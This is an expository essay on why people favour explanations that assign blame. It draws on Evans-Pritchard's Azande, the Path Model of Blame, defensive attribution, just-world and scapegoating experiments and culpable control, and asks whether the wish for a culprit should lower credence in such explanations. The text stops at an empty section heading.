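# Why people prefer explanations that assign blame, and whether that motive should lower our credence in them

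## What a blame-assigning explanation claims

A blame-assigning explanation is one in which a person or group caused a harm and was at fault for it. Rival explanations attribute the harm to accident, nature or chance. After a fire, an epidemic or a building collapse, people often favour the explanation that blames someone, and psychologists and anthropologists have long studied why. Whether that preference is a reason to believe such explanations less is a separate question for the theory of evidence.

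### The Zande granary

*Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, by the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1937), gives a classic description of the preference. The Azande of central Africa often sit under their heavy granaries during the hottest part of the day, and an old granary sometimes collapses on them. Every Zande knows that termites eat the supports and that people sit there for the shade, but neither fact explains why the granary fell when these particular people were under it. Evans-Pritchard's European readers would have called that a coincidence, but the Azande believed a witch had brought the two events together.

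The Pitt Rivers Museum's catalogue entry *?Zande granaries* calls the granary case hypothetical, but Evans-Pritchard met real cases like it and describes many in his chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*. One man had gone at night to inspect the beer he was brewing for a mortuary feast, held up a handful of burning straw to see by, and set fire to the thatch. He described all this himself, and he was also convinced, as were Evans-Pritchard's companions, that witchcraft had caused the disaster. The two explanations were compatible. The Azande compared witchcraft to the second spear in a hunt, which a second man plunges into an animal already wounded, so that both spears kill it.

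Evans-Pritchard's earlier paper *Witchcraft* (1935) gives a reason for picking out the second spear. Witchcraft is the only cause on the list that permits intervention, because it comes from a person. People can confront a neighbour, who will typically say that he is very sorry and had no idea he was doing it, and blow water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill.

The Azande blamed witches for only some misfortunes. If a pot cracked in the kiln and someone found a pebble in the clay, people attributed the crack to the pebble. In doubtful cases the potter would blame witchcraft while others blamed bad workmanship, and Evans-Pritchard found that sufferers and onlookers disagreed in this way about many small misfortunes. He also noticed that when one tribesman speared another, nobody needed to look for a witch, because there was already someone to take vengeance on. When the killer came from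 another tribe, the dead man's relatives or his prince did look for one. Evans-Pritchard's account may be too neat. In *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, the anthropologist Peter Geschiere contrasts the account's orderly "explanatory system" with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise.

Evans-Pritchard observed that a Zande accusation always refers to both a misfortune and an enmity. The misfortune suggests that some witch is at work, and the enmity suggests a name. People asked the oracles only about those they were on bad terms with. So grounds for believing "a witch did this" were not grounds for believing "my neighbour did this", or vice versa.

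### Four claims in one sentence

In an invented case, a warehouse burns at night and two people die in it. Neighbours blame the owner. It then turns out that inspectors had fined the owner for faulty wiring.

"The owner is to blame" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four:

1. A human act or omission caused the deaths.
2. The owner was the one who acted, or failed to act.
3. The owner knew of the danger, or should have known.
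4. The owner had no excuse.

The list condenses a model that the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe present in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). On their account, a person who blames someone first notices that an event violated a norm, then decides that an agent caused it. Without an agent, the person may feel anger or grief but has nobody to blame. The person then judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, blame depends on the agent's reasons. If not, it depends on whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and was able to. Malle and colleagues add that anyone who blames in public owes others grounds for it. People will accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but they won't accept a claim that a particular man deserves blame without a reason.

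Other psychologists doubt that people work through the questions in that order. In *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, Alicke, Rogers and Taylor argue that people blame immediately, as a hypothesis that later evidence may or may not revise. Yet their criteria for blame are much the same: control over the behaviour, the causation and the outcome. The disagreement is therefore about how people reach a judgment of blame rather than what that judgment claims.

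According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame, some philosophers think blame is mainly an emotion and others think it is mainly a judgement. Only the judgement can be true or false, so only it can be more or less probable.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence. A charred junction box would suggest that the wiring started the fire, but it would not show who had the duty to maintain the wiring. A lease might show that. The fine is good evidence that the owner had heard about bad wiring, but it does not show that the fire began there rather than in a tenant's heater. An electrician's receipt from the week before would bear on whether the owner had an excuse, and on little else. The claims are still related, because wiring bad enough to earn a fine is also more likely to catch fire. The fine is therefore some evidence that the wiring started the fire, though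 how much has to be worked out separately.

In 1899 a Pennsylvania court had to distinguish fault from cause. A motorman was driving a streetcar through the borough of Sugar Notch in a violent windstorm, well above the local limit of eight miles an hour, when a chestnut tree blew down on the car and injured him. A jury found the borough negligent for leaving the tree standing. On appeal, the borough's lawyers argued that the motorman's speeding was the real cause, since at any other speed he would not have been under the tree as it fell. Justice Fell, in *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, called the argument ingenious and "somewhat sophistical". He wrote that the motorman's arrival at that moment was "the merest chance", since a slower car might just as readily have been hit and a faster one might have escaped.

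The lawyers had asked the Zande question, why this man at this moment, and had answered that somebody was at fault. They were right that the motorman was speeding and that the tree would probably have missed him at another speed. But speeding does not make a car more likely to be under a tree when it falls. Fell allowed that the case might have gone differently if the tree had fallen in front of the car, because speeding could then have made it impossible to stop. If lightning burned the warehouse, the owner's fine is irrelevant to the fire, just as the motorman's speeding was irrelevant to the accident.

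### Malice, negligence and mere causal contribution

A person can cause a harm without being at fault for it. Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, give the example of a wedding guest who slips and knocks over the cake. He certainly caused the mess, but he did not intend to.

Disaster survivors can also distinguish cause from blame. Massazza, Joffe and Brewin (2019), in *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*, asked 127 survivors of the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy to rate, from 0 to 9, how far various parties had caused the damage and how far they were to blame for it. Nature averaged 7.5 for cause and 5.5 for blame. Building firms averaged 4.6 for cause and 5.6 for blame, and the State and the municipality were also rated higher for blame than for cause. The survivors had first read a note explaining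 the difference between the two words, which may have sharpened the contrast. Even so, nature's blame rating was high for something that has no duties and cannot be careless. Those ratings varied widely, so some respondents probably used "blame" loosely.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, divides people who are at fault into four grades of culpability. People act purposely when they consciously aim to cause the harm, and knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They act negligently when they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, and their failure to see it is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Someone is liable for an omission only if they were physically capable of the act and had a legal duty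 to perform it.

An owner who set the warehouse fire for the insurance money acted with malice or, in the Code's terms, purposely as to the fire and perhaps knowingly as to the deaths. An owner who read the inspectors' notice and decided to take the risk was reckless. One who never thought about the thirty-year-old wiring may have been negligent. An owner who kept the building in good order and rented it to the two people who died there did nothing wrong, but still contributed causally to their deaths, since they would otherwise have been somewhere else. "The owner is responsible for those deaths" could mean any of these four things, and evidence that the owner contributed causally does little to show malice.

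Ignorance complicates the third and fourth claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a man who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. His mistake seems to excuse him, meaning that it blocks blame for an act that was wrong. But if he had ignored a sign above the button explaining what it did, his ignorance would be his own fault, and most philosophers hold that such ignorance excuses a person only partly or not at all. An owner who left the inspectors' letter unopened would be in much the same position.

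People vary in how much weight they give to states of mind. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports that blame and punishment depend on outcomes much more than judgements of wrongness do. People blame the same reckless act more harshly when the harm is severe, partly because they infer more carelessness from a worse result. Two deaths will therefore tend to make the warehouse owner look more careless than the same fire in an empty building would, although the owner knew the same things in both cases. Some laws do not require the third claim. Many jurisdictions once exempted dog owners from liability for a first bite, assuming they could not have known the dog was dangerous. These jurisdictions now hold owners strictly liable, so a finding of liability is not evidence that the owner was careless.

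### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

Credence is how confident someone is in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. A prior probability is the credence a person holds before counting some piece of evidence. Odds are the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

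By Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that a pebble in the clay broke a pot, and then sees a kind of crack that is three times as probable with a pebble as without one.

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 43%.

The evidence makes the pebble explanation more likely, but its probability is still below one half. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the explanation is true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change that probability, however vivid it is.

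Blaming someone for a harm combines four claims, so the accusation can never be more probable than the least probable of them. If someone gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a human act or omission caused the harm, and 0.8 to each of the three further claims assuming the earlier ones are true, they should give the whole accusation a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. The accusation is then probably false, even though each claim is fairly safe given the ones before it.

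### Wanting it to be true and wanting to believe it

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way shaped by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. In the standard account, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished the goal of being accurate from directional goals, which are wishes to reach one conclusion rather than another. People with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those they consider most likely to give the answer they want. But in *The case for motivated reasoning*, Kunda argued that people can reach a desired conclusion only to the extent that they can construct a justification for it that seems reasonable. The warehouse case is hard partly because a fine for faulty wiring makes such a justification easy to construct and is also real evidence.

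"People want a culprit" can mean several things. A person may want a claim to be true, or may want to believe it, and can even want to believe a claim they want to be false. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls self-deception "straight" when people believe what they want to be true, such as that their children are not taking drugs, and "twisted" when they believe what they want to be false. His example of the twisted kind is a jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, though he does not want her to be having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-deception (2023) covers both kinds by describing the motive as a desire or emotion that favours acquiring and keeping the belief.

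The warehouse neighbours are probably closer to the jealous husband. Few of them can want it to be true that a man they know let two people burn to death. They may still want to believe it, because the belief gives their anger an object or lets them feel that their own buildings are safe. A relative of the dead who is suing the owner may well want the accusation to be true. People can also wish for somebody or other to be at fault. That wish favours the claim that a human being caused the fire, but not the claim that the owner did. Something else must direct suspicion at the owner, as enmity directed it among the Azande, and here it might be an old grudge or good evidence.

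### Two questions about the owner

The neighbours may favour the explanation that blames the owner because they want a culprit, or because they have noticed over the years that warehouses seldom burn down at night unless somebody has been careless. A neighbour could have both reasons. They blamed the owner before the fine came to light, which might suggest prejudice, or that they already knew what sort of landlord he was.

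Even if we were certain that the neighbours wanted a culprit and would have blamed the owner for the fire whatever had happened, the wiring would be just as faulty. But knowing this might change how strongly their accusation should affect an outsider's credence that he is at fault.

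## The view that people blame because they want a culprit

The warehouse neighbours may blame the owner because they want somebody to blame. Psychologists who explain blame in this way have proposed four main motives. Blaming someone may make people feel safer, let them go on believing that the world is fair, relieve guilt or helplessness, or justify a dislike they already felt. One neighbour could have all four motives at once, but some would lead them to blame the owner and others to blame the two people who died.

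Experimenters usually test for a motive by giving everyone the same evidence about the cause and changing a detail that should affect only what people wish to believe, such as how badly the victim is suffering. If blame then changes, people's wishes are a likely reason. The method works only if the changed detail is not evidence about the cause, and in some of the best-known experiments it may have been.

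### Defensive attribution

The social psychologist Elaine Walster observed in 1966 that people mostly sympathise with the victim of an accident. But if the accident is serious and they think about it long enough, they start to suspect that the victim could have avoided it. They think, for example, that the man whose house flooded should have built it further from the river, or that people persecuted for their politics should have seen what was coming and emigrated.

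Walster proposed that people assign blame out of fear. An accident that happens at random could also happen to the observer, but if somebody could have prevented it, the observer can hope to avoid a similar one by taking more care. Chance is a more frightening explanation when the accident is more serious, so people would be expected to assign more responsibility as the harm increases. Psychologists call a judgement about causes or responsibility an attribution, and this idea became known as the defensive attribution hypothesis.

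In Walster's experiment, participants learned about a man whose parked car had rolled down a hill. In one version it hit a tree stump, and in another it injured two people. Participants held the man more responsible when people were hurt, although he had done the same thing in both versions.

Fear is not the only possible explanation. Alicke (2000) points out in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that participants also learned that the man might not have set the handbrake properly. The injuries may have upset them and made this lapse look more negligent, whether or not they feared a similar accident. Walster's result is therefore stronger evidence that people assign more blame when outcomes are worse than that fear is the reason.

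In 1970 the psychologist Kelly Shaver proposed that a different fear can make people lenient. People who can imagine themselves as the driver may worry less about being hit by a runaway car than about owning one, and they would want leniency if that happened to them. Shaver described events to participants and varied how closely the person involved resembled them. Participants assigned less responsibility when the resemblance was closer. On Walster's view, a fatal warehouse fire should make everybody harsher, whereas on Shaver's, other warehouse owners should be more forgiving than people who have never owned one.

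Many experiments followed, and their results conflicted. Jerry Burger's 1981 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 22 studies, found that people hold someone who causes an accident more responsible when the consequences are severe and, as Shaver expected, less responsible when that person resembles them. Jennifer Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis also found that worse outcomes bring more blame. The effect still does not appear in every study. In the master's thesis *Attribution of responsibility for a bad accident*, 180 participants read about a man or a woman in a mishap with mild or severe consequences and did not assign more responsibility when the consequences were severe.

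Most of these experiments used small, invented accidents. *To Blame is Human* (2022) reviewed studies of large-scale crises and found a small positive relationship between severity and blame in most of them. The strength of the relationship varied with the type of crisis and with who was said to be at fault, and less with whether researchers asked about "blame" or "responsibility".

A small average effect cannot explain much of the blame that follows a disaster, and some of the effect may not be defensive. We can learn almost nothing about a runaway car's handbrake from whether the car hit a stump or two people, but two deaths in a warehouse fire are some evidence of a locked exit or a missing alarm. Neighbours who blame the owner more because people died may be frightened, or they may be reasonably inferring that the building was unsafe.

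### Belief in a just world

The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens that belief. According to Lerner, people who think the matter over usually respond with sympathy. A quicker, more intuitive reaction is to defend the belief by finding something wrong with the victim. Observers can decide that the victim is a bad person, which psychologists call derogation, or that the victim caused the suffering, which is blame.

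In a 1966 experiment, Lerner and Simmons had participants watch a fellow student receive electric shocks. According to Alicke, participants tended to disparage the student, especially when the student had accepted the shocks to help others. This judgement seems unlikely to be based on evidence, since accepting pain for someone else's sake is normally a sign of good character. Lerner's theory can explain it, because suffering is more unjust when the victim is a better person.

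More recent experiments have not always found the effect. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020), the first meta-analysis of this research, pools 55 results and argues that people derogate innocent victims more when the situation has a strong emotional impact. If so, a participant who reads a paragraph about a stranger may not be upset enough to need a defence.

In *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame*, Hafer, Rubel and Drolet (2019) suspected another reason for the weak results. People know that others disapprove of blaming victims, so they may avoid doing so openly but still favour causes the victim could have controlled.

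The researchers showed 254 Americans a video of a 21-year-old woman who had lost her legs and hands after sepsis, a bacterial infection of the blood. She had been about to start nursing school, and was still in hospital and extremely distressed. The video did not mention how she caught the infection. The researchers then told some participants that a second video would show her doing well, back at school with state-of-the-art prosthetics. They told the others only that it would give more information about her condition, so that they would expect her to go on suffering.

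Before the second video, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how likely certain events were to have caused the sepsis. Having unprotected sex and getting a tattoo at an unlicensed parlour were largely under the woman's control, while scraping a knee and stepping on a nail were not. A separate group of 50 people had already judged the two pairs about equally likely to cause sepsis.

Participants who expected more suffering rated the controllable causes 3.44 on average, compared with 2.95 among those who expected her to be doing well. The two groups' ratings for the nail and the scraped knee did not differ significantly. A second study, with 296 people, found a smaller difference in the same direction, 3.12 compared with 2.82.

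This is some of the cleaner evidence for a motive, because how well the woman is recovering has almost no bearing on how she caught the infection. If people had simply wanted any explanation, they should also have raised their ratings for the nail and the scraped knee. But the motive did not overwhelm their judgement. The uncontrollable causes averaged 3.83 across all participants in the first study and 3.71 in the second, so even those who expected more suffering seem to have thought bad luck the likelier cause.

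When the researchers asked directly how much the woman was to blame, the average answer in both studies was about 2.3 out of 7, and the expected suffering made no significant difference. Hafer and colleagues conclude that people blamed her indirectly, in a way that others would mistake for medical opinion. In a third study, they asked participants why the researchers were asking such questions. Of the 31 people who had seen the direct questions about blame, 19 mentioned blame or something similar, compared with 3 of the 32 who had seen the questions about causes.

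Participants also may not have blamed her at all. Someone can think a tattoo was the likely cause without thinking that a 21-year-old should have known the risk. An accusation involves claims about knowledge and excuses as well as cause, and in these studies the expected suffering affected only judgements about the cause. That is still a distortion, and the same mistake could lead a juror or an investigator to judge fault wrongly.

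The pattern also appears outside sepsis. Hafer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bal and van den Bos told participants about the victim of a car accident and asked how many alcoholic drinks the victim had had beforehand, although the story had not mentioned alcohol. Participants guessed a higher number when the researchers had increased the threat to their belief in a just world, but not when the researchers had also led them to focus on other people.

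### Scapegoating to relieve guilt or regain control

In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), Rothschild, Landau and colleagues define scapegoating as blaming, and often punishing, a person or group for a harm that is due in large part to other causes. They propose two motives. People who feel partly responsible for a harm can reduce their guilt by shifting the responsibility to somebody else. People who face a harm that nobody can explain feel less in control, and a culprit gives them something they can understand and perhaps act against. Similarly, blaming a witch for a misfortune gave the Azande someone to confront, which blaming coincidence would not have done.

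In the first of three experiments, 114 people on a university campus in the American Midwest filled in one of three questionnaires. One, meant to make people feel guilty, asked about environmentally harmful habits, such as driving when they could have walked. Another, meant to make them feel helpless, attributed environmental destruction to "unknown sources" and asked whether they had any control over tornadoes or droughts. The third asked neutral questions about personality. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment for environmental destruction. The average rating was 3.94 after the neutral questionnaire, 4.53 after the one about habits and 4.66 after the one about unknown sources. Statistical analysis linked the higher ratings after the habits questionnaire to guilt, and those after the unknown-sources questionnaire to a reduced sense of control.

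However, the people in the neutral group had read nothing about environmental harm, so a simple reminder of it could have made the others angrier at oil companies. The second experiment dealt with this by giving all 61 participants, psychology students aged 18 to 25, the same description of the dangers of climate change. The description came from a fake scientific article, which went on to name young Americans as the main cause, or middle-aged Americans, or to say that scientists could not determine the cause. Participants then wrote a few sentences about themselves. Some described something that made them feel like a good and decent person, and others described something in their lives that they controlled completely. Finally they rated international corporations on the same scale of blame and punishment, with these averages:

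| Cause of climate change named in the article | After writing about being a good person | After writing about something they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans (the participants' own group) | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Unknown | 4.37 | 2.92 |
| Middle-aged Americans | 3.52 | 3.38 |

Some of these differences could be reasonable, since a reader who learns that middle-aged Americans are the main cause has less reason to suspect corporations than one who learns that the cause is unknown. But writing about their own good character gave students no information about who is changing the climate, and it still cut the blame for corporations from 4.15 to 2.90 among those whom the article had accused. Writing about something they controlled had a similar effect on students who had read that the cause was unknown. Each task worked only against the matching threat, as one would expect if there are two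 separate motives.

The weakness is the small sample of 61 people, about ten in each of six groups. The two reductions amount to roughly two standard deviations, which is a very large effect for writing a few sentences. Effects that large in groups that small often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with more people, so the size of these deserves little trust until larger experiments on loss of control confirm it.

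The third experiment tested whether a scapegoat has to be believable. The researchers gave 64 students either the article accusing young Americans or the one saying the cause was unknown. They then asked each student about either oil companies, a believable culprit, or the Amish, an unbelievable one because they avoid much modern technology. On a scale from 1 to 6, students rated the oil companies' contribution to climate change at 4.78 and that of the Amish at 1.93.

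Among students whom the article had accused, those asked about oil companies then reported less guilt than those asked about the Amish (3.17 against 4.25). They were also less willing to act on global warming, for example by giving a talk at a primary school. Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those asked about oil companies felt more in control of their lives (4.81 against 4.11).

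An unbelievable culprit therefore gave less relief than a believable one. The experiment cannot show whether the Amish provided a little relief or none, because every student had some group to consider. Older theories, including the psychologist Gordon Allport's, held that people choose weak and vulnerable scapegoats. Rothschild and colleagues think their result favours Peter Glick's more recent view that a scapegoat has to seem powerful and malicious enough to have done the harm. The result also fits Kunda's point that people need a reasonable-looking justification for a conclusion they want to reach.

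One result went against the model. Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those asked about oil companies felt more guilt than those asked about the Amish, 4.17 against 2.95. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that oil companies may have reminded them of their own driving and use of electricity. If so, the companies should also have reminded the accused students of these things, but those students felt less guilt.

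Also, oil companies do contribute to climate change, so blaming them is scapegoating, on the definition above, only if people give them more than their share of the blame. A rating of 4.5 out of 6 is not obviously too high. The experiments are evidence that guilt and helplessness can increase blame, but not that people who felt neither blamed the companies the right amount.

### Culpable control

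In the three accounts so far, people want a culprit because of their own fears, faith in justice, guilt or helplessness. Mark Alicke's culpable control model starts instead from a hostile reaction to the person accused.

According to Alicke, blame should depend on how much control a person had. A careful judge would assess this by asking whether the person acted freely and on purpose, whether the act caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the harm. But observers also react immediately, and largely unconsciously, with approval or dislike. They may dislike the act, its outcome, or the person's reputation or race. A hostile reaction leads to what Alicke calls "blame-validation" processing, in which observers review the evidence in a way that favours blaming the person they dislike.

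They can do this by requiring less evidence than usual, by treating the same evidence as more damning, or by looking for further evidence mainly on one side. Alicke's example of the lower standard comes from Kassin and Garfield, whose participants read the transcript of a murder trial. Those who also watched a video of the actual crime scene were willing to convict on less evidence than those who saw a different crime scene or no video.

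In one of Alicke's own experiments, participants read about a homeowner who shot a man he took for an intruder in an upstairs bedroom. Some read that the dead man was a violent criminal who had burgled other houses nearby, and others that he was the daughter's boyfriend, collecting clothes for a trip to the beach. Participants thought the homeowner's two beers and bad mood had played a larger part in the shooting when the victim was the boyfriend. Yet these opinions did not statistically explain how much they blamed the homeowner. Alicke concludes that participants first blamed him because of the outcome, then used the beers to support that judgement.

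Mazzocco and Alicke (1999) tested whether people search for evidence one-sidedly. Participants were given a case in which a subway passenger felt threatened by four teenagers who had asked him for money, fired two shots and killed one of them. They could then choose to read the testimony of three out of four witnesses, two for the prosecution and two for the defence. Of those told that the teenagers were star athletes collecting for their football team, 75% chose more prosecution than defence testimony, compared with 40% of those told that the teenagers were gang members with a history of robbery and assault. The passenger knew neither fact when he fired. Still, it isn't an error to read the prosecution's witnesses first, as long as one goes on to read the defence's.

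The best-known test of the model, reported in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke 1992), predates the model. Alicke gave 174 students a story about John, who was driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car at a crossroads and injured its driver. Half the students read that John was hurrying home to hide his parents' anniversary present from them, and the other half read that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Each story also included one other possible cause of the crash: oil on the road, a branch covering the stop sign, or another driver who ran a stop sign.

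When the students had to name the single primary cause of the accident, 69 of the 87 who had read about cocaine named John, as did 43 of the 87 who had read about the present. When the other driver had run the stop sign, 17 of 29 named John in the cocaine version and 8 of 29 did in the present version, so a majority picked John in the first and the other driver in the second. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated John 6.50 as a cause when he was hiding cocaine and 5.70 when he was hiding the present. Alicke reports no effect of the motive on how much money they would have awarded the injured driver.

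John's speed, the road and the collision were the same in both stories, so the contents of the parcel should not have affected what caused the crash. But the students may have inferred from the cocaine that John might drive more recklessly or might have taken some. The story gives no sign of either, though a student who assumed one of them would have been using the cocaine as evidence rather than merely disliking it.

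Another experiment in the same paper leaves less room for such guesses, because a coroner supplies the facts. A man named Starn poisons his business partner, either deliberately, to get control of the business, or carelessly, by using the wrong jar while cooking. The coroner reports whether the partner would have lived without the poison and whether the poison was enough to kill him. The 382 students rated Starn and three other possible causes from 0 to 10, and Alicke subtracted the average of the other three ratings from Starn's.

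| What differed between the stories | Starn's relative score as a cause |
|---|---|
| The partner would have lived without the poison, or would have died anyway | 4.98 against −0.95 |
| The poison was enough to kill him, or was not | 4.33 against 0.15 |
| Starn poisoned him on purpose, or by accident | 2.75 against 1.94 |

Starn's intention affected how much of a cause he seemed to be, even when the coroner's findings were the same, but only by 0.81 points. The two medical facts made differences of 5.93 and 4.18 points. When people have clear evidence about what caused a death, they mostly base their judgments on it.

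Alicke expects this. On his model, hostile reactions have the most influence when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, and people who notice their own bias can partly correct for it. Other experiments address whether people then revise their first impressions even-handedly as evidence comes in. Alicke also allows that the wish for a culprit is only part of why people blame. People tend to favour human causes over environmental ones, partly because it is easier to imagine a reckless driver slowing down than a rainstorm stopping. This tendency would lead even someone with no wish for a culprit to favour explanations that assign blame.

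### Who gets the blame

Just-world belief mainly predicts blaming the victim, because a person who deserved to suffer is no threat to a just world. Punishing a third party could also restore a sense of justice, but in a case like the sepsis patient's there is nobody else to punish. Walster's hypothesis allows blaming either the victim or a third party, since someone afraid of floods can take comfort in thinking that the victim built too near the river or that an engineer neglected the dam. Shaver's version predicts that people will excuse a victim or a culprit who is like themselves.

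The scapegoating model predicts that people will blame a third party, preferably a powerful one outside their own group. Culpable control predicts that they will blame whoever they like least, who may be the victim. In the story about Starn, the partner had a liver disorder caused by either alcoholism or diabetes. Students rated his alcoholism 5.69 as a cause of his death and his diabetes 5.06, although the coroner gave both conditions the same role.

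When an accident has both a perpetrator and a victim, a more severe outcome seems to increase blame mainly for the perpetrator. In *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, Moroi asked 153 undergraduates to assign responsibility in four traffic accidents. They assigned more to the perpetrators when the outcome was worse, but not to the victims, and the main test did not support Shaver's idea about resemblance. In *Perceived freedom, accident severity and empathic value as determinants of the attribution*, 192 participants also held perpetrators more responsible for severe accidents, and showed no clear sign of derogating the victims. People may turn against the victim chiefly when there is no one more plausible to blame. The warehouse neighbours, who can blame an owner fined for faulty wiring, would then have little reason to suspect the dead.

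*Attribution of Responsibility in a Campus Stabbing Incident* (Hill, 1975) applied the defensive attribution hypothesis to a real crime, using a questionnaire about a stabbing that had severe consequences for one young woman and less severe ones for her companion. The answers were compatible with the hypothesis. However, the two versions of the hypothesis make opposite predictions for women, who identified most closely with the victim. On Walster's version, women had more reason to fear a similar attack and therefore to believe that the victim could have avoided hers, whereas on Shaver's they had more reason to excuse her.

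The participants in these studies were onlookers, but people who have suffered a harm themselves also often stress what other people did. In a survey of 321 survivors of motor-vehicle crashes, those whose injuries needed medical treatment held other drivers more responsible than themselves, the road or the weather. Survivors of less serious crashes divided responsibility about equally between themselves and others. Defensive attribution would predict this difference, but the survey relied on the survivors' own accounts, and perhaps the badly injured really were more likely to have been hit by someone else.

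Survivors of natural disasters can attribute the damage to a cause that is nobody's fault, and they do. Massazza and colleagues found that Italian earthquake survivors rated nature well above building firms as a cause of the damage, although they blamed the two almost equally. If these survivors wanted a culprit, they still recognised the earthquake as a cause. Their blaming of building firms does not prove that they wanted a culprit either, since badly built houses are more likely to collapse in an earthquake.

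## The view that people blame because the evidence suggests a culprit

Most blame, perhaps including the Italian survivors' blame for building firms, may follow the evidence. Psychologists who take this view think people blame somebody when what they know about an event suggests fault, and change their minds when they learn more. They accept that people sometimes want a culprit, but doubt the wish explains much.

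### The Path Model of Blame

The most detailed version of this view is the Path Model of Blame, the theory by Malle and colleagues behind the four claims in an accusation. In this model, a person's answer to each question determines what they ask next.

The warehouse neighbours first ask whether anybody caused the fire. If they decide that the owner did, they ask whether he meant to. If he lit the fire on purpose, they consider his reasons, and they will blame him far more if he wanted the insurance money than if he burned his own building to keep a larger fire from reaching the street. If he did not mean to, they ask whether he had a duty to prevent the fire and then whether he could have prevented it. They ask about duty first because judging it usually takes less information. Anyone who knows that he is the landlord knows that he had some duty to keep the wiring safe, but finding out what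 he could have done might mean reading the inspectors' reports.

People do not always take these steps slowly or one at a time. Someone who hears of a school shooting can answer most of the questions at once. People also answer some questions from what they already believe, as when members of one group assume that a rival group always means to harm them. Malle and colleagues suggest that people treat a question as settled once an answer seems probable enough. A wish for a culprit could lower that threshold, so the model allows for bias. Malle and colleagues think the bias is usually small, because other people may check an accuser's grounds, which gives accusers a reason to stay close to the evidence even in private judgements.

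Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the questions in two ways. In one test, participants read about bad events and could ask any questions to decide who or what was to blame. They asked about causes first. Once they knew a person had caused the event, they asked whether the act was intentional, and if it was, they asked about the person's reasons. If it was unintentional, they often asked whether the person could have prevented the event, though they also asked about background details and other people who might have played a part. In the other test, the researchers offered participants particular pieces of information. Participants were quickest to accept whichever piece came next in the model, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

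Monroe and Malle found signs that people consider the reasons for an intentional act but the preventability of an accident. They told participants, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. Some participants then learned Eric's reason for doing it, which implies that he meant to. These participants took longer to revise their judgement than those who learned whether he could have prevented it.

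These experiments are good evidence about what people want to know, but weaker evidence that people use the answers fairly. Someone who had already decided whom to blame would ask much the same questions in much the same order.

### Whether people revise blame even-handedly

Monroe and Malle tested whether people blame fairly by looking at how they revised their judgments. Participants read about an offence, rated how much blame the offender deserved, then learned one more fact and could change the rating. The new fact was whether the offender had acted intentionally, whether his reason was good or bad, or whether he could have prevented the harm. People who want to blame should readily raise their ratings in response to aggravating facts and resist lowering them in response to mitigating ones.

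In the four studies that Malle and colleagues describe, participants raised and lowered their blame ratings about equally in response to new facts, whether those facts concerned intention, reasons or prevention. Their final ratings also matched, on average, those of a control group who received all the facts at once and gave a single rating, so first impressions seem to have had no lasting effect.

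In *People systematically update moral judgments of blame* (2019), Monroe and Malle reported a fuller series of six experiments. Students, internet users and members of the local community all adjusted their blame to the strength of the new information, again about equally in both directions. They did so even when another task took up part of their attention. If people had a quick urge to blame and needed effort to restrain it, distraction should have made them harsher. Bias did appear in the sixth experiment, where participants judged members of an outgroup. Monroe and Malle attribute this to people feeling less need to justify an accusation against an outsider.

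The symmetry is strong evidence against the idea that a wish for a culprit distorts every judgement of blame. It is weaker evidence against Alicke's model, which predicts bias mainly when the evidence is ambiguous or when people choose which evidence to look at. Monroe and Malle gave participants clear facts that they had no reason to doubt, whereas the warehouse neighbours have to find and interpret the facts themselves. Equal revision in both directions also does not prove that the ratings were right. If everyone was too harsh by the same amount throughout, the control group would have been too, and the two groups would still have agreed.

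Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities*, found a much larger bias against outsiders. They ran a game in Slovakia in which members of the ethnic majority could punish a bystander who had done nothing wrong. When nobody had suffered harm, participants treated bystanders from the Roma minority no worse than those from the majority. When somebody had harmed a member of the participants' own group, participants punished Roma bystanders more than twice as much as majority bystanders.

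This is strong evidence that harm makes some people want to punish somebody, and that minorities are at particular risk. But participants could punish the bystander without believing that the bystander had caused the harm, and the game gave them no reason to believe it. In ordinary life, people who punish someone usually have to say what that person did, so a wish to punish might lead them to believe an accusation, but the game did not test this.

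### Rereading the driver and the homeowner

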